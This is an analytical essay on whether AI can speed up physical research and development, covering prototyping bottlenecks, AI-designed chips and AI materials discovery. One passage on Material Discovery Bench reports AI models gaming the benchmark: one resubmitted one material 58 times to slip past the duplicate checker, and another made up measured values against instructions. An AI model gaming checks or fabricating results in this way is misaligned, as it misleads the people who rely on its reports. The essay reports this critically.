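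Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, writes that it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly tries values from 0 to 0.83. In Jones's example with *s* at one-third, those values give ceilings from 1.5 to about 11, so 2.25 is only one possible limit. At the lowest ceiling, more thinking hardly matters, while at the highest it could raise frontier growth above China's rate.

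The limit on research can also rise. In the same paper's model of AI research, each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit about 11-fold. Research reaches that limit only if there is enough AI labor to do the automated tasks. Fast enough automation could therefore overcome bottlenecks, as in Davidson and colleagues' network model. However, neither θ nor σ shows whether automating a task removes the delay or only replaces the worker.

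### Trammell's limit on parallel work

A different objection concerns how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but doubling the inputs to research may not double its useful output, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

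In standard growth models, the exponent λ accounts for some duplicated effort, but every doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. With λ at 0.75, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort would make progress about 180,000 times faster, so a year's progress would take about three minutes, at least until ideas became harder to find.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that such extrapolations are implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, and they will probably need several rounds of this before the factory works much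 better.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology to the usual model. It covers whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine them. Effective research is then the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current tools can use. If a project can use only one million researchers but has ten million, the other nine million add nothing. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the limit, because engineers could try many changes at once without stopping the production line.

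Two kinds of constraint limit how much intelligence can speed up research. Trammell calls one of them serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen in order. It affects even AI research, because each stage of a training run depends on the results of the previous one. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make a single run shorter.

The other constraint is coordination. A million AI researchers need to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across promising ideas. They have some advantages over people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and read their experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together. He expects automation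 to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination and thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Whether growth explodes then depends on how fast the limit rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit never matters and the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to keep growth steady, automation may raise the growth rate once, without making it rise indefinitely.

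Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to use them, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. So his argument is mainly about timing. It shows that we can't use the past relationship between researchers and progress to predict what ten million times as many researchers would do, because the difficulty of doing research in parallel may never have been the tighter limit.

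Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would show when extra agents start to duplicate work. We would learn little about gearboxes from it, though, because the agents could test their ideas on a computer. An AI company can improve its agents' coordination by changing software, but a gearbox maker that wants a better simulator first needs measurements from real gearboxes. The slower cases therefore seem more likely for industrial products than for AI research, although this is a guess with no data behind it.

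### What AI could shorten

Optimists can argue that the physical work will take less time than it does now. Robots can do some of it, simulators can replace some of it, and better judgment may make some of it unnecessary. How much time these changes save depends on why the work is slow.

Suppose the ten-year gearbox project has three rounds. In each, engineers take 16 months to design a prototype, 8 months to build it and 16 months to run it until it shows wear. Fast thinking removes the design time and leaves three rounds of 24 months, which add up to the six years calculated using Amdahl's law.

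Robots could shorten the building because they can work at night and new parts need not wait for a free technician. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) predicts that discovery could go as much as 100 times faster once AI runs experiments without waiting for researchers to analyze the results and plan the next step. By Amdahl's law, removing those waits could give a 100-fold gain only if they took up at least 99 percent of the time. They may take up that much when the results of a two-hour chemical reaction sit unread for a week or more, but not in a 16-month endurance test, where the machine is running almost all the time.

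DeBardeleben adds that such laboratories are most useful where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardized, and less useful where research depends on large facilities or unique observations. If robots cut the time to build the gearbox from eight months to four, the three rounds would take five years.

A simulator can save whole rounds of building and testing by finding faults before anyone builds a prototype. It also lets engineers compare thousands of designs at once, which is why Trammell counts it as a way to raise his limit. But its predictions rely on real-world measurements and are most reliable near the conditions in which those measurements were made. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using simulations as filters, not as full replacements for experiments.

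They also warn that AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without meeting the real goal. The more they search, the worse this problem gets. If an AI system tries a billion tooth profiles, the highest scorer may be an excellent gear, or it may be the one that best exploits an error in the friction model. Only a physical test can show which it is. A good simulator might still remove one of the three rounds, and the project would then take 40 months.

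Better judgment about which designs to test could save more. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) treats the search for hypotheses as prediction over a vast number of combinations. It describes scientists increasingly using AI for this search where they once relied on theory or intuition. If one design in a hundred works, an engineer who picks at random needs about a hundred tests on average to find one that does. Using AI to raise the success rate to one in five would cut that to about five tests.

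This saves 95 percent of the tests, but not necessarily 95 percent of the time. If the engineer tests one design after another, the search gets 20 times shorter. If a rich company would have tested all hundred designs at once, better predictions save it 95 prototypes but no time. Running fewer experiments shortens a project only when it removes steps that would have happened one after another, for instance when the engineer learns enough from a failed test to make the next design work.

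Reusing existing data saves less when a design is new. Tomašev and colleagues point out that records from past conditions can't reliably predict what a change will do under new ones.

In the best case, the company builds several promising versions at the same time and at least one of them works. The project then needs only one round, with 4 months of building and 16 of testing. Finishing in 20 months instead of ten years is a sixfold speedup, compared with 1.67-fold from fast thinking alone. An economy that doubles every year would grow 64-fold during a six-year project, but only about threefold in 20 months.

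A single endurance test takes up most of the remaining time. Engineers can shorten it by running the gearbox hotter or under heavier loads than a customer would, if they know how to convert the result into years of normal use. This conversion is harder for slow damage such as creep, the gradual stretching of a material under load, because harsher conditions can make a part fail in a different way.

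## Why do new machines and chips still need physical prototypes?

Even with good simulators, engineers still build, test and fix prototypes, because a prototype is subject to every effect present in the test, including those that nobody expected and the simulation therefore left out.

A homemade robot joint shows the cycle on a small scale. Skyforest (2026), writing for the engineering site Hackaday, describes a motor and gearbox built by Brandon Lai, who hopes to make a humanoid robot. This was his second attempt, and it was meant to deliver 20 newton-meters of torque, or turning force. On the bench it delivered only 7, probably because his power supply could not provide enough current, so the test did not show what the motor could do. The gearbox also had too much backlash, meaning that one gear could turn slightly before pushing the next, because the parts fit too loosely. Lai hopes to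 fix many of these problems in another version.

A perfect drawing would not have prevented the backlash, because every real part differs slightly from its drawing. Suppose a gearbox has ten parts in a row, each accurate to within 0.02 millimeters. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about √10 times the error of one part, or 0.06 millimeters. But if one worn cutting tool made every part 0.02 millimeters too large, the errors would add up to 0.2 millimeters. Every part would pass inspection, yet the gearbox would still jam. Engineers can predict this in a simulator only if they know how errors on that production line are related, which they learn by measuring parts made there.

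Other faults come from interactions between parts. For example, heat from the motor may thin the gearbox's lubricant, and accurate models of each part alone could fail to predict this. Workers or robots may also trap grit in a bearing during assembly. Faults caused by wear take the longest to find.

### From chip design to working chips

If fast thinking can replace physical prototypes anywhere in industry, it should be able to in chip design. A chip's logic follows exact rules, and companies have spent decades improving their simulators because manufacturing mistakes are so expensive.

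Engineers first plan the chip's architecture, deciding what the chip will do and how to divide the work among its circuits. They then write the logic design in a language such as Verilog. Unlike an ordinary program, Verilog code runs all at once, because real circuits do too (SiliconANGLE, 2026). During verification, engineers check the design for errors using simulations and mathematical proofs. Finally, they turn the logic into a layout, a blueprint with the size and position of every transistor, and send it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

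The factory makes a set of masks, patterned plates that it uses to print each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. The wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months, one after another, because each layer sits on top of the previous one.

When the first chips arrive, engineers power them on and compare their behavior with the simulations. They can work around some faults in software, but for others they have to correct the layout, order new masks and wait for new chips. Engineers call this a re-spin. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper about an AI chip designer, describes it as the worst case.

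A chip that works may still be hard to mass-produce. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and a simple model puts it at

*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the chip. With a chip of one square centimeter and half a defect per square centimeter, about 61 percent of the chips work. Cutting the defects to a tenth per square centimeter raises that to 90 percent. Engineers find the causes of defects by examining real wafers.

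Nvidia had this kind of trouble with its Blackwell AI chip in 2024. The chip worked, but the company had to change a mask to raise the yield. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* cites reports that the delay of several months could cost Nvidia more than $10 billion in revenue in 2025. The company had some of the best chip designers in the world and a strong incentive to catch the problem earlier.

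### Which stages has AI shortened?

The clearest gains are in design. Gerard Williams, who helped design Apple's M1 processor and now runs the startup Nuvacore, says AI has shortened the company's early processor research from 7–12 months to 2–3, making this stage about four times faster (Levytam, 2026, *Former Apple Chip Architect Says AI Cuts Months From Early CPU Design*).

Nuvacore also changed the order of the work. Notarianni (2026) explains in *Dai chip Apple ai server IA* that designers normally start from a fixed instruction set, the list of commands a processor can carry out. Nuvacore develops much of the processor before choosing an instruction set, so the early work doesn't have to wait for that choice. But Williams has a company to promote, and there is no chip yet to test whether the faster research was as good. Golberg (2026) reported in *Après la puce M1 d'Apple, ses architectes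 défient Intel, AMD et Arm* that the processor existed only on paper as of December 1.

AI has also sped up floorplanning, the step in which engineers decide where to place a chip's main blocks. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the AI chip-design company Ricursive, says Google's AlphaChip cut this step from months to hours. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, so the layouts have already worked in manufactured chips.

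More recent tools use AI agents for much larger parts of the job. Kiro's *Bringing agentic AI to silicon development* describes how an engineer can ask an agent to write the test program for one part of a chip. The agent looks up the company's instructions and runs its design tools, repeating this until it has a result. Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, plans to release a platform called Autopilot by the end of 2026. Its seven specialized agents will work alongside a customer's own (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The launch shows that chip companies want such tools, but not how much time the tools save.

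Some agents can already go from a written description to a finished layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their system a 219-word list of requirements for a small processor. In 12 hours it produced several versions ready for tape-out, which performed roughly as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. *Design Conductor 2.0* reports an objection from the industry that the underlying AI models may have seen public designs for this type of processor during training, which made the job easier. The system may therefore have been doing something closer to catch-up than invention. The newer version took 80 hours to design a more unusual chip, an accelerator for an algorithm that compresses an AI model's working memory.

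#### Redwood

The most ambitious example is Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones. Architect Labs, the startup that developed it, announced in August 2026 that two people had written the specification and its AI system had then designed and verified everything else in under two weeks. The tests covered more than 95 percent of the design's code and planned functions.

Architect Labs ran the Redwood design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange to imitate another chip, but had not yet made Redwood as a chip of its own. An FPGA trial is a physical test that lets engineers run real software on the logic before paying for the masks used to manufacture the chip. Synopsys' *Skymizer Reduces Verification Cycles for AI Accelerator IP Development by 33%* credits FPGA trials with that reduction. Architect Labs found no bugs when it first moved Redwood from simulation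 to the FPGA.

But an FPGA cannot show how fast the final chip will run, how much power it will use or how many copies will work. Architect Labs estimates that Redwood would deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometer production line. R&D World points out that this compares a modeled result for Redwood with a measured one for Nvidia's product. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Peddie similarly calls the project "a prototype and a projection." Nvidia has announced a successor for the first half of 2027 with twice the current model's performance, so Redwood could lose much of its lead before a factory makes it.

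Redwood also shows how much the speed of the cycle depends on what engineers have to build. Architect Labs says it can change the specification and have a new, verified version running on the FPGA within 48 hours, unless it has to run slow design tools on the whole chip. Making the same change to a manufactured chip would take months.

#### Later designs

AI-designed processors announced since then have not settled the matter. In November, a startup reported that AI agents had invented a new type of processor, Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch* (Downing, 2026) reports that, in tests before manufacture, it had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune their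 designs. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, a small enough drop to suggest that most of the gain did not come from tuning to particular programs. But every figure comes from a model of the chip, and a fault in that model could affect the results for all 25 programs.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) provides the best dates for comparing design time with manufacturing time. Working evenings and weekends, Hickey directed a small group of AI agents that designed a modest processor and its software. The project began on July 6, 2026, and on August 10 Hickey submitted the first version of the chip to a shuttle, a production run in which many customers split the cost. The shuttle closed on September 7, and the estimated delivery date is May 12, 2027.

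The design took 35 days, and delivery was expected 275 days after submission. Designing the chip ten times faster would have saved about a month, and only if an earlier shuttle had been available. A large company could get its chips sooner by paying for its own production run, but its chip would also be much more complicated.

Hickey's agents used computer-checked proofs for much of the work, and no incorrect proof entered the project's records. But under his method, the proofs don't cover semiconductor physics, which affected the finished layout. Design tools had added almost a quarter of its logic cells just to repair timing, because electrical signals take time to travel and must not arrive too early or too late.

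### How much sooner would the chip arrive?

Designing a chip normally takes two to three years, according to Sequoia Capital. Suppose an advanced chip takes 30 months and needs one re-spin because engineers find a fault in the first version. The other figures below are illustrative round numbers, since the times vary a lot between chips.

| Stage | Months now | Months with design 10 times faster | Has AI shortened it? |
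|---|---|---|---|
| Design, from architecture to layout | 30 | 3 | Yes, in part |
| Manufacture and packaging | 5 | 5 | Not shown |
| First power-on and testing | 3 | 3 | Not shown |
| Correcting the design | 3 | 0.3 | Probably |
| Second manufacture and packaging | 5 | 5 | Not shown |
| Second round of testing | 3 | 3 | Not shown |
| Raising the yield for mass production | 6 | 6 | Not shown |
| **Total** | **55** | **25.3** | |

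Making design ten times faster shortens the whole project from 55 months to about 25, which is 2.2 times faster. Instant design would save only another 3.3 months because the other stages would still take as long as before, a limit described by Amdahl's law. The saving is still substantial, since an economy that doubled every year would grow about 24-fold in 55 months and a little over fourfold in 25.

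If the first chip worked, there would be no re-spin, and the total would fall from 25.3 months to 17. That would now save more time than designing faster, so AI may help more by checking designs than by producing them. Architect Labs' report that Redwood reached the FPGA without bugs may therefore matter more than the two weeks.

Some of the manufacturing time is also avoidable. Wafers spend part of that time queuing for machines, and factories can move urgent ones to the front. Engineers can set aside half-finished wafers so they can fix a fault in the upper layers of wiring without starting again from bare silicon. An economy with plenty of robots could build more machines and shorten the queues, but it would still have to print the layers in order.

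### Is design the easy part?

Most machines lack the exact rules that make chips easy to simulate. Keil (2026), in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, expects AI to surpass human hardware engineers at design soon, perhaps very soon, but argues that much of the work will remain because information gets lost in both directions between the computer and the physical world. It is hard to make an object that exactly matches a digital design, and hard to measure that object completely enough to reproduce it in a computer.

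According to Keil, even a machine made entirely of standard parts needs compatible ones, delivered to the right place. SpaceX once delayed a test firing of its Falcon 1 rocket on a Pacific island because it needed a capacitor, a tiny electrical part, and the only store with one in stock was about 6,000 miles away. Custom parts are harder to make. An engineer designs a bracket and gives the file to a machinist, who chooses the block of metal, a way to hold it, the cutting tools and their path. Different choices give slightly different brackets, and the small errors accumulate when engineers put many such parts together. Complex machines also need parts from outside suppliers, which adds more people to coordinate.

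The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published the essay, has invested in manufacturing companies, so it stands to gain if investors decide that production matters more than design. That is a reason to check the argument against cases rather than dismiss it, and the capacitor and machinist examples are both realistic.

But the argument shows more clearly that hardware takes skill than that it takes time. A machinist's choices are mostly judgment, which AI could learn from enough records of cuts and the parts they produced. AI could also order a spare capacitor in advance, or coordinate a hundred suppliers without waiting for meetings.

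Keil's own drone, for example, took him eight months to build. The parts arrived in February, and he forgot about them until June. He assembled the drone and set it on fire in July, crashed it into a neighbor's roof in August, and only then downloaded a flight simulator. Forgetfulness caused half of the delay, and practice in the simulator might have prevented the crash. The unavoidable physical work might have taken a few weeks.

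### How fast can the cycle go?

An optimist can accept that prototypes are necessary but deny that they have to be slow. Engineers can save time by building many at once, as in the gearbox example. AI makes this more attractive because it can produce extra designs in little extra time. Krishna and colleagues' system produced several versions of its processor in the same 12 hours. Building in parallel works well when engineers know what they are unsure about, such as which of several gear shapes will run most quietly, but it doesn't help with a mistake that all the versions share.

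Companies can also build cheap prototypes and run them until they break, instead of spending years trying to avoid every failure. They can use data from each failure to correct the simulator, so the next design starts from better predictions. Architect Labs similarly used measurements from the FPGA to calibrate its estimates for Redwood.

SpaceX's first two Falcon 1 rockets failed for different reasons. The company launched the first in March 2006. A fuel leak caused a fire, and the rocket fell back within a minute. Investigators traced the leak to a corroded aluminum nut. The second rocket reached space a year later, but liquid sloshing in a tank made the upper stage lose control before it could reach orbit.

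The third rocket, launched in August 2008, had a new engine that kept pushing slightly for a moment after it shut down, so the lower stage bumped into the upper one just after they separated. SpaceX had tested the engine on the ground, but the leftover thrust was so weak that air pressure at ground level hid it. The test data were accurate, but only for ground-level conditions, so a simulator corrected with those data alone could have missed the thrust too.

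SpaceX fixed the problem by waiting longer after engine shutdown to separate the stages. Its fourth rocket launched eight weeks after the third and reached orbit. The earlier gaps between launches had been 12 and 16 months. The last gap was shorter because the company already had the hardware for another rocket and needed to change only the timing.

The first success came 30 months after the first launch. Building four rockets at the start and launching them all in the same week would not have cut this to a week, because the first failure kept engineers from seeing the next problem. When a rocket falls back within a minute, they can't observe how liquid sloshes in the upper stage several minutes later.

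A more capable designer might have prevented some of the failures and reached orbit on the second attempt. SpaceX's engineers had considered sloshing before the second flight and judged the risk acceptable, and the physics of the leftover thrust was well known. But the designer would have had to pick out these two dangers from a long list of possible problems with a new rocket, most of which never occurred.

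## Can AI find and make new materials quickly?

Some new machines depend on new materials, such as a steel that wears more slowly or an insulator that lets a chip cool faster. News reports often say AI has "discovered" thousands of materials, using the word for four different achievements: predicting that a compound would be stable, making a sample of it, confirming that the sample has the intended properties, and producing the material in bulk with consistent quality. A factory needs all four, but so far AI has sped up prediction far more than the rest.

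### Predicting stable compounds

A compound is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. Researchers estimate this on a computer by comparing the energy of the proposed compound with that of the best mixture of known compounds containing the same atoms:

Δ*E* = *E*(compound) − *E*(best mixture)

If Δ*E* is negative, the compound should be stable. Such a compound lies on the convex hull, the boundary formed by the lowest energies available for each combination of elements. Chemists usually calculate the energies with density functional theory, which approximates how electrons behave in a crystal.

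*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a set of Google DeepMind neural networks that estimate a crystal's energy quickly enough to sift through more than a billion variations on known crystals. The researchers checked the most promising ones with density functional theory and used the results to train the networks for the next round. They found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when they were also compared with one another. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

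By the last round, the slower calculations confirmed more than 80 percent of GNoME's predictions, but that figure compares one computer method with another. The best physical evidence is that other researchers had independently made crystals matching 736 of the structures. These matches support the predictions, but they don't show what share of GNoME's candidates can exist outside a computer, because nobody has tried to make most of them.

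The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the candidates and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful all at once. The news feature *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?* reports that more than 18,000 of them contain very scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so manufacturers are unlikely to want them even if they are stable.

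### From prediction to sample

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tries to make predicted compounds. Its robots weigh and mix powdered ingredients, heat them in a furnace and grind up the product. They then measure the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

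Other chemists soon disputed this. The calculations behind the predictions give every atom a fixed place, so iron and cobalt, for example, alternate in a regular order. In a hot furnace the two may mix at random instead, and the disordered crystal may be one that chemists have known for decades. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the 41 claimed successes was new and that two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds.

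In a 2026 *Author Correction* to the paper, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials." They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. They still count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and many samples contained large amounts of other compounds.

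The corrected result is still impressive as automation. In under three weeks, robots made 63 percent of a list of compounds that the lab had never tried. But the result is weak evidence that AI can find new materials.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Only eight formed an ordered crystal with the intended composition, and three of those were already known. Three of the eight were new by the team's strictest standard. Ten other targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted crystal, and eleven separated into several different compounds.

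The databases were also often inconsistent. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Better screening would have avoided most of the failed attempts. Eleven of the 34 targets passed three checks that a computer can run in advance: a low predicted risk of disorder, an energy below the hull, and a structure that small vibrations would not break up. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this rule using the same 34 compounds, so it may work less well on others.

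Success also seems to depend on how well chemists understand a type of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-studied family. Another team tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides from combinations of elements with no known three-element compounds, and none formed. If that pattern holds, predictions are least reliable for the unfamiliar materials that frontier growth might need most.

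### How a self-driving laboratory chooses its next experiment

A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, in which robots run experiments and software chooses the next one. A common way to choose is Bayesian optimization. The software fits a model to the results so far, and for each untested recipe the model gives a predicted result μ (mu) and an uncertainty σ (sigma). The software then picks the recipe with the highest value of

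μ + *k*σ

where *k* sets how much weight it gives to uncertainty. Suppose one recipe should give a yield of 60 percent, give or take 5, and another 50 percent, give or take 20. With *k* = 1 their scores are 65 and 70, so the lab tries the less certain recipe, which might turn out much better and will teach the model more.

A-Lab's software also uses chemistry to choose recipes. It begins with up to five for each target, based on published recipes for similar compounds. If none gives a yield above 50 percent, a program works out which pairs of ingredients reacted and what intermediate compounds they formed. It then looks for a route that avoids intermediates leaving too little energy to drive the last reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, the intermediates in the early recipes left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for that reaction. The program found a route that left 77, and the yield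 rose by about 70 percent.

The program can also infer the outcome of some recipes from earlier results and skip them, so it learns more from each experiment. This cut the number of possible recipes by as much as 80 percent. But 30 of the 36 successes came from the initial recipes, which drew on published knowledge. Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes that A-Lab tried produced their target.

By June 2026, A-Lab was running the cycle of planning, making and measuring roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). People still set the research direction and improve the machines. The robots work through the night, but if a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, they may have to stop until a graduate student gets an alert, logs in remotely and tries to fix the problem using the lab's cameras.

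The chemical reactions have not become 100 times faster. In the 2023 experiments, each sample spent four hours at its set temperature, and A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day by running four furnaces around the clock. Four hours was sometimes too short. Slow reactions explained 11 of the 17 failures, and two more targets formed when the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures. Di Gianluca and colleagues kept some of their samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

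Still, delays of hours or weeks are short compared with a 16-month endurance test. An economy that doubles every year would grow by about 14 percent during ten one-week experiments run in a row.

The number of candidates is a bigger problem, but robots could solve it by building more laboratories. At A-Lab's 2023 pace, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable candidates, so trying them all in a year would take about 310 laboratories. Those laboratories would have to handle more kinds of compound than A-Lab, which in 2023 accepted only targets expected to be stable in air.

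Some self-driving laboratories are already much faster because their products are quick to make and measure. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes one that can make and test an estimated 216 solar-cell devices in a workday. The US Department of Energy's *Advances In AI for Science* reports that, in 48 hours, researchers ran 180 automated tests of ways to separate rare-earth metals. In both cases, the researchers already knew what kind of product or process they wanted and were looking for the best version. Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* raises the possibility that AI is better at this kind of improvement than at finding entirely new materials.

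### Can AI write the recipe?

Robots need a recipe from a person or a program to make a compound. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) compared a chemist's recipes for a family of oxides with a large language model's, and carried out each recipe twice. For known compounds, the chemist's recipes worked 83 percent of the time in the first round and the model's 75 percent. For previously unreported compounds, the rates were only 17 percent for the chemist and 22 percent for the model, even though the team counted any sign of a new compound, intended or not, as a success.

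In a second round, after seeing the first results, the chemist scored 22 percent on the unreported compounds and the model scored 14 percent. With so few trials, these gaps are weak evidence of which is better. A language model might be able to replace the chemist at this task with little loss, but neither could reliably identify how to make a new compound. The team made its most interesting find by accident, when an ingredient reacted with the platinum crucible holding it and formed Ba₃PtO₅, a compound with a new type of crystal structure.

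#### Material Discovery Bench

*Material Discovery Bench*, published in August 2026 by the startup Discovered Materials, set seven AI models the harder task of finding a new electrical insulator for chips that conducts heat well. Chip companies want to stack memory directly on top of processors, which would save energy by shortening the distance data travels. But the insulators inside chips conduct heat poorly, so the stack would overheat.

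Each candidate had to meet several thresholds at once in simulations:

- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per meter-kelvin
- a dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field, below 10
- a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6, two measures of stiffness
- a crystal structure that small vibrations would not break up

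All seven models succeeded at this part, and together they found more than 500 previously unknown candidates. They also had to write a recipe for depositing each material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes using criteria written by experts in the field, who also checked and calibrated its grading. Discovered Materials gives a full breakdown for four of the models.

| Model | Candidates found per run | New candidates submitted | Critically flawed recipes | Plausible recipes |
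|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 222 | 96% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 160 | 88% | 0 |

The other three models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced no plausible recipe either. A critically flawed recipe is one that a reviewer would refuse to try. Most of these failed because they offered no reasonable way to form the intended crystal, and some would have been dangerous. The remaining recipes, except for the single plausible one, could be attempted but were unlikely to work.

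Some models also cheated. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. It described larger and larger blocks of the repeating crystal, and the program that checked for novelty did not recognize them as duplicates. Opus 5 did this ten times in one run. In another run, Fable 5 made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row, although it had instructions to submit only measured values.

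The benchmark has important limits. A language model did the grading, and a plausible recipe may not work when someone tries it. Thin films of unknown materials are especially hard to make, so the result doesn't contradict the better scores that Bassen and colleagues found for oxide powders. The seven models are also no longer the newest. Discovered Materials has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops AI agents for finding chip materials. It raised $9 million, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026). The company said in August that it was trying to make the one candidate with a plausible recipe, but by early December it had not announced a success.

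### Companies with their own laboratories

Several companies now think AI needs its own laboratory to get better at this work. Periodic Labs raised $300 million to build one. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME. Cubuk said that theory and simulation are not enough for solid-state physics, and that one of the company's goals is to discover new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance (Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026)).

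Fedus explains the need for a laboratory in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so a model trained on papers learns almost entirely from successes. Papers also leave out details that affect the result, and two groups doing the same experiment may reach different conclusions. Periodic therefore records what its scientists expected, what they did and what happened, including failures.

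Periodic's main result so far is Neon, an AI model for interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns that it released in September 2026. Neon was trained on data from Periodic's own laboratory and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. It could help avoid the kind of mistake that led to the A-Lab dispute. Neon is a better way to identify materials, but the superconductors are still a goal.

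Fedus also gives some support to the view that fast thinking will matter. Soon after the company set up a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could understand and asked for help.

On December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to Amazon Discovery Labs, where its researchers will use the AI and robotic laboratories of the startup Lila Sciences. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), the program will start with data-center cooling, lower-carbon fuels, packaging coatings, and the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Amazon has not yet announced any results.

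Amazon will count a material as a discovery only when it works in real use, which is a stricter standard than most. A coolant, for example, would have to stay stable at the scale of a full data center. Amazon says materials often pass a laboratory test and then fail because they cost too much, wear out quickly or can't be made in large enough quantities.

### From sample to sale

The teams behind GNoME, A-Lab, Periodic Labs and Material Discovery Bench have not announced a material that is on sale, so their work can't yet show how long the whole process takes. The essay *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* says that, to its author's knowledge, no new material has emerged from GNoME. Other companies may be selling materials that AI helped to find without saying so.

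Kristin Persson, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper, told SciTechDaily that getting from a computation to a commercial product takes a long time. The material must have the right properties, work inside a device and be cheap enough to make at scale. AI can improve the odds by giving companies more candidates, but someone still has to scale production up from a few grams of powder to a reliable supply.

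Even small batches can be inconsistent. Bassen and colleagues followed the chemist's recipe for one barium cerium oxide twice, and it worked only once. They suspect that small differences in furnace temperature, humidity or the quality of the ingredients caused the different results. A manufacturer has to find and control such differences in batches thousands of times larger, where the middle may heat more slowly than the edges.

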